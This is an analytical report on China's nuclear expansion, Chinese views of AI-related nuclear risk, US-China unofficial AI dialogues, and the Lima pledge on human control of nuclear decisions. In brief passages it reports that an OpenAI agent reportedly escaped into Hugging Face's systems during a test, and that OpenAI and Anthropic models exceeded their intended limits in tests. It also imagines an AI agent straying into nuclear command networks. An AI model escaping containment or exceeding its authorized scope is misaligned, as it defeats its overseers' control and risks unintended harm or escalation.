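| | Fear for survivability | Wish for respect | Drive for parity | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force size | Grows until retaliation is secure, then levels off | Grows until Washington changes its attitude | Heads for about 3,700 warheads | About 290 in 2019 and 620 in 2026 |
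| Silos | Many, to absorb an attacker's warheads, with some perhaps empty | Many, in places where satellites will see them | All loaded, with several warheads per missile where possible | 350 new silos, of which China may have loaded over 100 |
| Submarines | Quiet ones, even if that means waiting | A fleet that China can display | About 14, like the American fleet | Six, with more of the same noisy type under construction |
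| Launch on warning | Very useful, because silos cannot move | Optional | Expected, because the United States and Russia can do it | Satellites, radars and drills, but no published rule |

Silos and faster launch fit the survivability explanation well. If American nuclear warheads can destroy every silo, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies found in its simulation, the missiles inside are useful for retaliation mainly if China fires them before the warheads land. The submarines fit the explanation less well, because a planner who cared only about survival might have waited for a quieter design, but Xi told naval officers in 2018 that China's sea-based nuclear forces "need to massively develop".

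China has also put its nuclear forces on display. In September 2025 it paraded land-, sea- and air-launched missiles together for the first time. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. The Pentagon believes the submarines in service already carry the newer JL-3, so the launch may have been a demonstration as much as a test.

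No single motive explains all of China's nuclear development. Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, tested six models against China's forces and other indicators. They found strong evidence that China seeks a secure second strike, great-power status, and a "nuclear shield" to deter the United States from intervening over Taiwan or using a few nuclear weapons there. Nuclear superiority was one of the two models with the least support. Kristensen and colleagues also attribute the silos to several motives, including prestige and a better balance between mobile and fixed missiles.

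Zhao adds that nobody may have designed the force as a whole. Xi gave the PLA a broad mandate to build quickly and protected it from outside scrutiny, so officers could make many of the detailed choices. This would explain why parts of the build-up don't fit any strategy well, and would make it risky to infer the leaders' intentions from the number of silos.

### What AI could have added

Zhang and Zhao disagree about motives, but both place the important decisions between 2012 and 2016. Construction of the silo fields began in March 2020. Most Chinese writing on AI and nuclear forces came after those decisions. Luo Yi's warning that AI could help an enemy find nuclear weapons appeared in 2019, and Ding and Jiang's fuller argument followed in 2025. Fear of AI is therefore unlikely to have determined the scale of the build-up. Older worries about American sensors, precise conventional weapons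 and missile defences could have done so, and AI may since have given the leadership another reason to continue.

China's purchases of mobile launchers are a better test of the specific fear that AI will find them. A government that expected this to happen soon would presumably stop buying them. China has instead doubled the number of launchers in its DF-31A brigades, from six to 12 each, and equipped seven brigades with the DF-31AG, whose launcher drives better off-road. Launchers that can leave the road have many more places to hide, so these purchases suggest that the PLA takes tracking seriously but still thinks its launchers can evade it. They do not show whether the PLA is worried about AI or only about satellites.

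Faster launch has a similar history. Cheng quotes the Academy of Military Science's 2013 textbook, which described launching before enemy warheads land, and cites articles from 2016 onwards by Rocket Force engineers on the subject. China's ability to launch this quickly has since improved. Erickson (2025), summarizing the Pentagon's latest report, says China can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and issue an alert in three to four minutes. If a submarine-launched missile took 14 minutes to arrive and China detected it as quickly, its leaders would have roughly ten minutes to decide whether to launch. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. The Pentagon, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), treats this as practice for launching before enemy warheads land.

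Launching on warning also requires warheads on the missiles, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had only about 24 mounted. Xi has dismissed the Rocket Force's commander and other senior officers for corruption, and Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him less likely to hand warheads over to the force in peacetime. China's alert level may therefore depend as much on whether Xi trusts his generals as on what American technology can do.

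### Two fears that recommend opposite policies

Two fears are common in the Chinese literature: that an attack could disarm China, and that automated systems could carry a crisis out of control. China's nuclear preparations mostly follow the first fear, which gives leaders a reason to shorten the time between warning and launch. The second gives them a reason to lengthen that time, keep warheads in storage and answer crisis calls from the other side.

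China's conduct in crises gives little sign that its leaders fear AI-driven escalation. CSET quotes senior American officials who believe that China manoeuvres dangerously near US forces "to coerce a change in lawful U.S. operational activity". Leaders who expected a collision to set off an automated battle would be less willing to use collisions as a threat. The Chinese and US armed forces did reopen their communication channels in late 2023, and China notified the United States and France before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But governments took such precautions long before military AI, so these steps are weak evidence that Chinese leaders had AI in mind.

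Easing the fear of being disarmed could make crises safer. Kristensen and colleagues point out that leaders with a larger and more capable arsenal may worry less about losing it and so be less likely to overreact. For that to happen, they would have to feel secure enough to wait after an alarm. They lose much of this benefit if they also adopt launch on warning.

### How well the articles predict decisions

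Chinese specialists have a mixed record of anticipating policy. Their worst failure was not foreseeing the largest expansion in the history of China's nuclear force. Zhao reports that shortly before foreign researchers revealed the missile silos in 2021, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still arguing in their articles that the deterrent was credible and needed only modest improvement.

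Military writing on early warning was a much better guide, since the textbook and the engineers' articles described faster launch years before the Pentagon reported the drills. An insider's explanation also proved reliable after a 2013 defence white paper left out the no-first-use pledge and some foreign analysts suspected a change of policy. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general at the Academy of Military Science, replied that the paper simply had a different format, and later white papers included the pledge again.

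These cases suggest that PLA texts about procedures and equipment are more informative than specialists' opinions about how large the arsenal should be. The civilian academics who write most openly about AI and nuclear weapons probably know the least about either subject. According to Semafor's summary of Zhao, even many top officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy.

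Authors also have reasons to publish fears that their leaders do not share. An article that blames American AI for instability suits a government that wants to criticize Washington. An engineer who describes an American lead strengthens the case for funding Chinese research. Others adapt arguments from American journals, which may only show that they keep up with the field. Leaders can also influence what authors write. After Xi called for a "powerful" missile force in 2012, its commanders published articles on the importance of his instruction.

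There are good reasons not to dismiss the articles. Most are in Chinese and in specialist journals, so the intended readers are mainly colleagues and officials at home. PLA officers, defence engineers and civilian academics describe many of the same dangers. They also discuss Chinese weaknesses, which would be odd in propaganda against the United States.

Agreement among Chinese strategists is weaker evidence of real concern when they have all read the same American studies, and they may admit weaknesses to seek funding. The most convincing passages are specific complaints that could not have come from foreign articles, such as the Dalian Naval Academy writers' remark that the armed forces still keep some records on paper. Fears about what American AI might do could much more easily have come from foreign work.

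Chinese institutions also disagree about policy. The 2013 textbook describes launch on warning as compatible with China's no-first-use pledge. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said it would violate the pledge and called on all nuclear powers to abandon the practice. Either source alone could leave a reader confident but mistaken about what China intends.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

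The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* concludes that the changes visible so far do not clearly show what arsenal China wants or why. If Zhang's survivability explanation is right, the arsenal should level off once China considers its retaliation secure, as it did in the 1980s, and limits on American missile defences should make that happen sooner. If Washington accepted such limits and China kept building at the same rate, that would seriously weaken Zhang's explanation. Large-scale production of new plutonium for weapons, followed by growth well beyond 1,500 warheads, would make it much more plausible that China is seeking parity.

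What China does with the silos could also help reveal its motives. If it leaves many of them empty and spends the money on tunnels, decoys and quieter submarines, it probably cares most about its deterrent's survival. If it loads them all and shows them to foreigners, it is more likely to be seeking respect or parity. Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration is pushing for such visits. Inspectors could count missiles but couldn't tell why China built them. Beijing's answer to the proposal might reveal more about its motives than a visit would, because a government that relies on uncertainty about its missiles has more reason to refuse than one that wants to impress.

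Determining whether fears about AI shape China's nuclear policy would require evidence specific to AI. Orders to vary launchers' routes and appearance specifically to confuse image-recognition software would show that the Rocket Force takes the danger seriously. A speech in which Xi linked AI to the survival of the deterrent would show that the concern had reached China's top leadership. Better camouflage alone would not be enough evidence, because camouflage also works against human analysts.

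## What Chinese participants have said in unofficial talks with Americans

Chinese specialists also discuss these fears with Americans in unofficial talks. Track II talks are between experts from outside government. Officials and serving officers also join Track 1.5 talks, but speak only for themselves. The two governments have never held a sustained official dialogue on nuclear weapons, so for years these meetings were almost the only place where an American could question a Chinese missile officer.

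### Nuclear talks from 2004 to 2019

A series of Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons began in 2004. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) review the series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. Both attended many rounds, and Santoro helped organize them. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for nearly all of the talks. For most of the series, the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran them with the Naval Postgraduate School and two Chinese institutes, one affiliated with the PLA and the other with the Foreign Ministry. Participants normally met twice a year, alternating between Beijing and Hawaii.

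The Chinese delegates came to the early rounds with prepared statements. After three to five years they spoke more freely, and by the late 2000s they sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from the missile force did not attend at first. Later they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually they presented papers at the table.

In almost every session, the Chinese delegates looked for a sign that the United States would not try to take away China's second-strike capability. They described the threat as a disarming strike combined with missile defences. Chinese authors have since added AI to that combination. The delegates wanted Washington to pledge publicly that it accepted mutual vulnerability. Senior Americans replied that mutual vulnerability was already an "objective fact", but that no president could say so to Congress or to allies such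 as Japan.

From the early 2010s, the same delegations also expressed growing confidence that China's retaliatory forces would survive an attack. Expressing fear supported their demand for limits on American missile defences, while expressing confidence helped deter an attack. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what the PLA thought about its missiles.

Chinese delegates denied that China wanted parity, but said it might deploy a larger and more varied force if it had to. At a Track II meeting in Beijing in autumn 2019, Chinese academics and analysts warned that American reconnaissance near PLA bases on the coast could lead China to increase its forces. China began building the silo fields the following spring. The Chinese participants had warned that the arsenal might grow, but apparently did not indicate how much or how fast.

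The most useful exchange that Santoro and Gromoll describe was about satellites. Chinese participants reasoned that the American military depends so heavily on satellites that destroying them quickly would make the United States back down. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could in some circumstances justify a nuclear response. The Chinese participants seemed not to believe this at first, but both sides then took the subject more seriously. Correcting this misunderstanding may have been more useful than years of prepared statements, because China might well consider attacking the satellites that search for its launchers.

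Washington had always wanted the series to lead to official talks. Beijing said it would begin them "when the conditions are ripe", but did not say what those conditions were. Several Chinese participants supported official talks, but one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". The Chinese side failed to host a round in 2018 or 2019, and no missile-force officers came to Hawaii in May 2019. The Americans then suspended the series.

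### Liu Chong on the Shanghai talks

Experts from the two countries met again in Shanghai in March 2024, for their first in-person nuclear talks since the pandemic. Liu Chong, an arms-control specialist at CICIR, wrote about the meeting that September in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs*. Jingdong Yuan and Liu's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* contains the article in English and an introduction by Yuan.

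Liu Chong thought the two sides agreed on less than they had before the pandemic. In earlier talks, American scholars had said that the United States could accept its vulnerability to China without declaring it. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar said that the United States could accept retaliation with a few warheads, but not an "existential threat" from dozens or hundreds. That limit would be hard for China to meet. If a tenth of its roughly 620 warheads survived a first strike and got through, that would be about 60, although not all of China's warheads can reach the United States.

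Chinese scholars reasoned from the new definition that a larger Chinese force would make an American first strike less attractive without making a Chinese one more likely. If the United States had no plans to strike first, it should therefore have no objection. They drew the alarming conclusion that if it did object, it might want to keep the option of attacking, or of threatening to attack in a crisis.

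The conclusion does not follow, because Washington could object for other reasons. It may fear, as Li Bin describes, that a more secure China would use its conventional forces more aggressively. A larger Chinese nuclear force could also threaten American nuclear weapons. But a Chinese planner who hears that the United States will tolerate only a few retaliatory warheads has good reason to ask how Washington would keep the number that low.

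According to Liu Chong, the participants disagreed significantly about how AI, hypersonic weapons, space and cyber capabilities would affect strategic stability. They broadly agreed that these technologies could speed up escalation and make crises harder to manage. He doesn't say who took which position on AI.

### How the AI dialogue began

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS deals specifically with AI. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, described its origins at a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In July 2019, Tsinghua's annual security conference in Beijing held a session on AI. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked the chairperson of Tsinghua CISS, a former vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security.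 The first round took place that October.

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, said the founders worried about an arms race, in which each country might cut its own safety work because it thought the other did not understand how AI systems fail. Before the first rounds, the two teams therefore exchanged memos on how each thought AI could fail. Meserole believes the memos weakened the case for rushing, because each side could see that the other knew about the dangers.

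Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the funders. The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. They held their ninth round in Munich in February 2024 and had completed 11 by January 2025. By June 2026 they had held 14, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua CISS essay collection.

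Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, has led the American team. The Chinese participants who have spoken or written publicly about the work include Xiao Qian, Dong Ting and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has also taken part. He and Ding Yi wrote the fullest Chinese argument that AI could make an American first strike look possible. Tsinghua CISS has a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round.

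For the first few years the teams published nothing about the talks, which made it easier to speak openly. They then worked on vocabulary. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, each team wrote its own definitions so that readers could compare them. The first six entries covered basic terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Dong said at the January event that working out why the definitions differed was more useful than agreeing on a single definition, and that this work continued when more substantive talks had become difficult.

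### Games about accidents

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios for the dialogue. She told the Brookings audience that she began with short hypothetical cases, including one on AI and nuclear use. When the teams later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side in games about escalation from an AI mistake. She wrote the scenarios so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. Sometimes the Chinese team proposed the scenario, and the differences between the two teams' scenarios showed what each considered most dangerous.

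Suppose an unmanned boat from country A sinks a patrol ship from country B without orders from A's government. Players from both countries can work on the problem together, since neither government wanted the sinking. They can ask what A should tell B, how B could check it, and how long B should wait before responding.

Games like this one leave little room for the fear that the United States might deliberately hunt Chinese missiles. If the scenario begins with an accident, a player who suspects an attack is wrong. The broad agreement the teams report on accidents and human control is real, but it comes partly from games about dangers both countries would want to avoid.

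Lu Chuanying said the games had taught him that, in war, AI could give commanders better information quickly but could also create uncertainty that led to escalation. Nearly all the players had stressed keeping humans in the loop. He concluded that countries should show restraint in developing and using military AI, and that the world urgently needed rules.

Lu also drew a lesson from negotiations on cyberspace, where governments had spent years discussing responsible behaviour but could not verify it, and so accused one another of breaking the norms. He thought AI talks could do better by concentrating on technical safety, because nobody wants a system that its owner cannot control. This is a good reason to start with safety, but it does not solve the verification problem, since a government can share its methods for testing drones without revealing whether it uses AI to look for submarines.

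An audience member asked whether the two countries were bound to have an AI arms race. Lu replied that China was very concerned about one and was restraining itself. Qi Haotian of Peking University is more candid in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. He writes that China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but that neither side is willing to look weak in military AI and each speeds up because it fears falling behind. Qi's account fits the PLA's published goals for intelligentization much better than Lu's does.

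The Chinese participants were also more doubtful than the Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Lu did not expect current methods to produce it, though Xiao Qian said that some Chinese scientists firmly did. In September 2026, Xiao pointed out that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai had begun to discuss AGI in public. Chinese views on AI can change a lot in 20 months, so remarks from the early rounds may not reflect what the same people think now.

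### A joint paper on AI-powered crises

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed a way to analyse military accidents and attacks involving AI, and three other participants replied to her. The exchange appears in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Her main concern is harm to civilians. She divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases:

1. **Initiation:** a system fails, or a government uses it in a provocative or dangerous way.
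2. **Action:** the other country sees a military system do something.
3. **Effect:** the action kills people or damages property, armed forces or the environment.
4. **Response:** the injured country limits the damage, fights the forces it blames, or retaliates.

If the response also relies on AI, a new failure can restart the sequence. For instance, a drone sent to destroy the base responsible for an accidental attack might hit a town, and both governments would then have to explain attacks they did not intend.

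Sisson separates technical failures from government actions. A technical failure may come from an error that engineers can identify, an error they cannot, or a natural disturbance to a signal. Governments may disrupt or destroy a system on purpose, by accident or through an unauthorized act. Better testing may prevent a software error, but it will not stop a government that means to cause harm.

Two governments cannot regulate every possible crisis at once, so they have to decide which to deal with first. One common method multiplies the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. Sisson offers two alternatives, which are to count the foreseeable scenarios for each kind of system, or to start with the technology closest to military use. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the methods can disagree:

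| Crisis | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Chance × deaths | Foreseeable scenarios | Technology ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone sinks a patrol ship | 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 | 40 | Now |
| An AI agent shuts down a power grid | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 15 | Within two years |
| A false AI warning starts a nuclear war | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 50 | 5 | Within ten years |

Multiplying probability by consequence ranks nuclear war first, while the other two methods rank the drone first. But if the real chance of nuclear war were one in 100 million, the product would fall to 0.5 and nuclear war would rank last. Nobody has data that could distinguish between those two probabilities. Sisson accepts that there is no agreed way to estimate them and that no ranking method is clearly better than the others. Her proposal is therefore most useful for making two governments explain why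 they fear different things.

### The replies to the joint paper

Sun Chenghao also thinks the probabilities are impossible to calculate. He suggests giving priority to technology that is close to use while watching for less mature systems that might suddenly advance. He wants engineers to keep detailed records of errors and of system decisions that differ sharply from what they expected. Over several years, these records could supply some of the missing data, at least for common failures. They would be of little use for estimating the risk of nuclear war, because it has to be prevented before there are any cases to count.

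Sun thinks it is often technically impossible to separate the nuclear and conventional roles of missiles that can carry either type of warhead, and that trying might even be counterproductive. He would rather improve ways to judge what an activated system is for. That may reassure an American commander who sees a DF-26 preparing to fire, but only if China is willing to share information it normally keeps secret. This approach also suits China because it could keep its dual-use missiles.

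Kahl is more concerned with how either country could check that the other is keeping an agreement. Like Ding and Jiang, he expects inspectors to have trouble finding AI software, and he adds that a drone with AI can look exactly like a drone without it. Inspectors would need so much access that their visits could reveal military weaknesses. He therefore proposes steps that would help even without inspections. The two countries could exchange their principles for testing military AI, announce exercises with drone swarms, and agree on how to communicate when a system does something unintended. They could also pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

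Xiao Qian devotes much of her reply to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. She applies the idea to American export controls, investment restrictions and talk of "winning the AI race", which China regards as attempts to hold back its development. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". She recommends that both countries define the areas too sensitive for cooperation, stop expanding them, and begin with less sensitive work on AI safety.

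If restraint on military AI has to wait for trust, as she argues, it may come too late for the crises in which it would be most useful. Kahl points out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached arms agreements while they distrusted each other. But export controls do affect the talks. Xiao said at the January 2025 event that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder, and a Chinese institute may find it difficult to defend cooperation with Americans the week after new sanctions.

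### Malfunctions that look like attacks

Xiao Qian most consistently expresses the fear that one country will mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. She raises it in the June 2026 collection and in Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, where her examples are a false warning, a misclassified object and an unintended cyber operation. A government that already distrusts its rival may retaliate before it has time to find out what happened.

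Xiao can now point to a civilian case. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from China's Z.ai helped to contain it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had reason to cooperate and could talk to each other. If an American military AI agent had entered a Chinese command network instead, the Americans might have had to reveal a secret operation to explain the accident.

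As a modest remedy, she suggests that government agencies first name emergency contact points for AI, which could later develop into a fuller system of crisis communication. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap": the people who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to manage a crisis. A contact point would be of little use if the official who answered could not understand the fault and had no engineer to ask.

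In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi proposes a channel for the two sides to check whether a dangerous AI-related event is real, whether it is local or spreading, and whether somebody has faked the signs of it. Each side's messages would include the time of the event, the sector affected, the likely source, any evidence of forgery and the steps taken to contain the damage. Officials would leave the question of blame for later.

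The details matter because a claim of accident can be weak evidence on its own. Suppose that half of all such incidents are accidents, and that a government always reports an accident truthfully but also claims an accident after 80 per cent of its deliberate attacks. Its claim would raise the probability that an incident was an accident only from 50 to 56 per cent. If it also had to supply technical evidence that it could always produce after an accident but could fake after only 10 per cent of attacks, a claim with that evidence would raise the probability to 91 per cent. But the most convincing evidence, such as the agent's instructions and logs, is also what an armed force would least want to share.

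Dong Ting applies the same idea to forged videos. She writes that a convincing video takes minutes to make but may take experts days or weeks to examine, and that a leader facing an angry public can hardly ask people to wait. She proposes that the two governments take a few hours to consult before responding politically to AI-generated material in a major incident. She cites the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent, when one message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy and be decoded. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the following year.

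### The proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi visited Washington, Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao published proposals for both governments in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarizes the proposals.

Sisson and Jiang are both trying to prevent an attack that no leader chose. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

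An operation can violate the intent of these rules even if a person starts it. Suppose an officer orders an AI agent to enter an electricity company's network. The agent finds a link to a military relay, follows it and disables equipment that carries nuclear launch orders, although nobody decided to attack nuclear command. For the rules to prevent this, a person would have to approve each target, and the software would have to stop reliably when it reached a new one. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have gone beyond their intended limits during tests, so commanders could not assume the software would stop.

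Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. He has acknowledged that this would take a lot of work. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, he calls for more research on actual military uses of AI to establish what such control means in practice.

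As AsiaOne describes them, neither author's rule forbids a cyberattack on nuclear command that a person has ordered. Kahl's pledge would rule out using AI for such an attack, whoever gave the order. His version is much safer for the country under attack, because a Chinese leader who loses contact with a missile brigade will not be reassured to learn that an American officer approved the operation.

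Finally, Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents because he fears that the two countries' automated cyber defences could escalate against each other at machine speed. A telephone call cannot stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could help in the following minutes or hours, when leaders are deciding whether to respond with missiles or aircraft.

Officials in Beijing may well not answer such a hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, questions the value of the existing military hotline after Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 balloon incident. She says Chinese officials do not want to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". For Jiang's hotline to work, a duty officer would therefore need standing permission to confirm simple facts, such as that an operation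 was unauthorized or that an investigation had begun. Only the leadership, not the experts who propose such channels, can give that permission. Xiao's contact points would face the same problem.

### Where the Chinese and American texts differ

The authors agree on a good deal, including human control and the need to talk during incidents. Their differences are mostly about what should come first and how much each side should reveal:

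| Question | American authors | Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| Where to begin | With an agreed way to rank dangers | Sun wants to add political trust and legal norms to the technical work, and Xiao puts trust first |
| Sources of danger | Faulty systems and government decisions, without blaming either country | The same, but Xiao also blames American technology restrictions |
| Openness | Kahl wants to exchange testing principles and announce exercises | Sun wants notice of deployments and reports after operations, while Xiao would begin with less sensitive subjects |
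| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | Sisson would require a human decision, and Kahl would rule out AI interference | Jiang would ban autonomous attacks |
| Communication in an incident | Kahl wants standard procedures and protection against forged messages | Jiang wants a military hotline, and Xiao wants contact points between agencies |

Sun's call for notice of deployments contrasts with China's position in the older nuclear talks. Chinese delegates in those talks treated secrecy as protection for a smaller force, and one compared American questions to a guest asking to look in the bedroom and the closets. Sun may be thinking of drones and other conventional systems, whose survival depends less on secrecy. Another possible explanation is that the PLA disagrees with him.

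The fear that American AI will find China's missiles and submarines is nearly absent from the joint work. Sun and Xiao do not raise it in their replies to Sisson. Jiang argued the point at length in a Chinese journal in 2025, but it is not among his proposals that AsiaOne describes. Qi raises it, along with the "use it or lose it" dilemma, in the collection that Tsinghua CISS published without an American co-author, and he suggests no-first-use pledges as part of the answer.

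Several things could explain the silence. The participants may want to publish proposals that both governments could accept, and no American government is likely to promise to stop looking for Chinese missiles. The participants may also want to avoid an accusation that would embarrass their hosts. They may consider accidents more urgent, but Jiang's earlier article makes that doubtful in his case. A reader who knew only the joint texts would conclude that Chinese experts mainly fear malfunctions, and would miss the half of the Chinese debate that concerns the American search for Chinese missiles.

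### What the organizers claim

Kahl told the January 2025 audience that the dialogue had identified human control of nuclear launch decisions as an area of agreement, and that he was proud to see Biden and Xi endorse the principle in November 2024. The timing supports his account, because Brookings had already listed this understanding among the dialogue's results earlier in 2024. But the two governments also held their own AI talks in May 2024 and could have reached the principle without the experts' help. Showing that the dialogue influenced the governments would require a memo or an official's account that traced the wording back to it.

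Those official talks, which went badly, are also a test of the organizers' hope that their discreet work would help prepare the governments to deal with each other. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who helps run the dialogue, calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and says the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Five years of meetings between experts had not prevented this. Officials may have ignored advice that would have helped, but that would also count against the claim that the dialogue influenced them.

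The idea of an incident channel has had more success. Qi proposed one in June 2026 and Jiang in September. At their September summit, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which American officials had proposed beforehand, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The experts may have helped, but hotlines are an old and obvious remedy, and neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings and Tsinghua proposals when AsiaOne reported on them.

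David Edelman, another American participant, makes a more careful case for the dialogue in the Brookings podcast. He says officials rarely have time to develop ideas in depth, and unofficial talks let experts explore them while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability is useful, but it also makes the talks' influence hard to prove, because a government need not disclose whether it adopted an idea or where the idea came from. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro (2022) asks whether the older nuclear talks influenced decision-makers or were merely "talk shops", and considers the question almost certainly unanswerable.

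### Who is in the room

The choice of participants affects what can be learned from the talks. The European Leadership Network's short profile *Tianjiao Jiang* lists Jiang as a member of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, the institute with Foreign Ministry ties that helped run the Track 1.5 series. Liu Chong sits on the association's council. Such participants know how officials think and can probably reach some of them, but they are unlikely to include anyone who rejects dialogue with Americans or says openly that China's deterrent is failing.

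Tsinghua CISS also has links to the government. According to Xiao and colleagues, it carries out research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, among others. They give these only as examples and do not mention the defence ministry. The Chinese participants the organizers have presented publicly are civilian academics, who may know little about the Rocket Force's launch procedures or which AI systems the PLA has bought. Jacquelyn Schneider said at the January event that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either country's military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

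Outsiders also have to rely on what the participants choose to publish. Closed sessions let people admit uncertainty or disagree with their own government, but the organizers choose which results to release, and they have an interest in showing funders that the meetings are worthwhile. But they also report failures. Xiao has said that political tension limited what the dialogue achieved, and Hass admits that some rounds seemed to make no progress.

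Participants may be even more cautious if they fear that taking part will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Xiao writes that experts need to be able to join without that worry. In the same article she criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the official AI talks, which left Americans to shape much of the agenda. Her criticism suggests that she was not just repeating government positions.

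The older series of nuclear talks remains the better source on the PLA, because missile officers presented papers there and answered questions, but it ended before most Chinese writing on AI and nuclear forces appeared. The AI dialogue covers the more relevant subject, but there is no public record of a Rocket Force officer explaining there whether the force expects American software to find its launchers.

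## What China means by human control of nuclear decisions

China and the United States have put in writing one idea from the unofficial talks, that people rather than machines should control the use of nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden endorsed it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Their one-sentence agreement was easy to accept because neither country was about to let software order a nuclear strike. It covers few of the uses of AI that Chinese authors fear.

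### The sentence agreed in Lima

Each government published its own account of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) refers to "human control, instead of AI", making explicit a contrast that the other two accounts leave to the context.

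In the American account, both leaders also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The ministry's English text leaves this out. The omission is odd, because China had used much the same language in its 2021 position paper on military AI. It probably makes little practical difference, since nobody could show that a country had been imprudent. But it leaves the nuclear sentence as the only commitment on military AI in both governments' accounts.

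Neither account defines "human control" or "decision", and neither provides for verification. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He called the sentence a basic principle to build on, but would not predict further steps. He said he had no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would honour the agreement.

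China gave up little by making the promise. Richter and Tom, who studied its early-warning plans, were already fairly confident that it would not automate retaliation. Human control also suits the Communist Party, which has always insisted on commanding the army itself. Lonergan notes that China regards AI as a risk to the Party's rule as well as to international security. China's leader has dismissed his missile commanders for corruption, and he has little reason to give their work to a program that he understands even less.

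### Three uses of AI that the sentence permits

Before a leader orders a launch, people or machines have to detect an attack, judge whether it is real, choose targets and draw up the options. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. It also leaves out conventional weapons, even those that could destroy nuclear missiles.

A program that only ranks alarms could still keep a decision from reaching the leaders. Suppose satellites record 500 sources of heat in one night, the program sorts them by how closely they resemble missiles, and the duty officers have time to examine only the top 20. An officer can look at the image of a forest fire ranked first and dismiss it, but if a real missile is ranked 21st, nobody tells the leaders, and they never get to decide whether to respond. This would not violate the Lima sentence, which covers decisions to use nuclear weapons but not a failure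 to consider using them. How much control people have depends on details that neither government has discussed in public, such as whether officers can see the other 480 alarms and whether a second program ranks the alarms separately.

A program that offers a single launch option takes over much more of the decision. Suppose it proposes firing 40 missiles at a list of targets and gives the leader four minutes to accept or refuse. The program complies with the sentence because a person still decides, but the software has chosen the targets, the number of missiles and the timing, leaving the leader only a veto. The veto is hard to use because a leader who refuses may lose the missiles and has no other plan on the screen. Staff officers could avoid this by writing several plans in peacetime, including one for waiting, and having the software report only which missiles can still carry them out.

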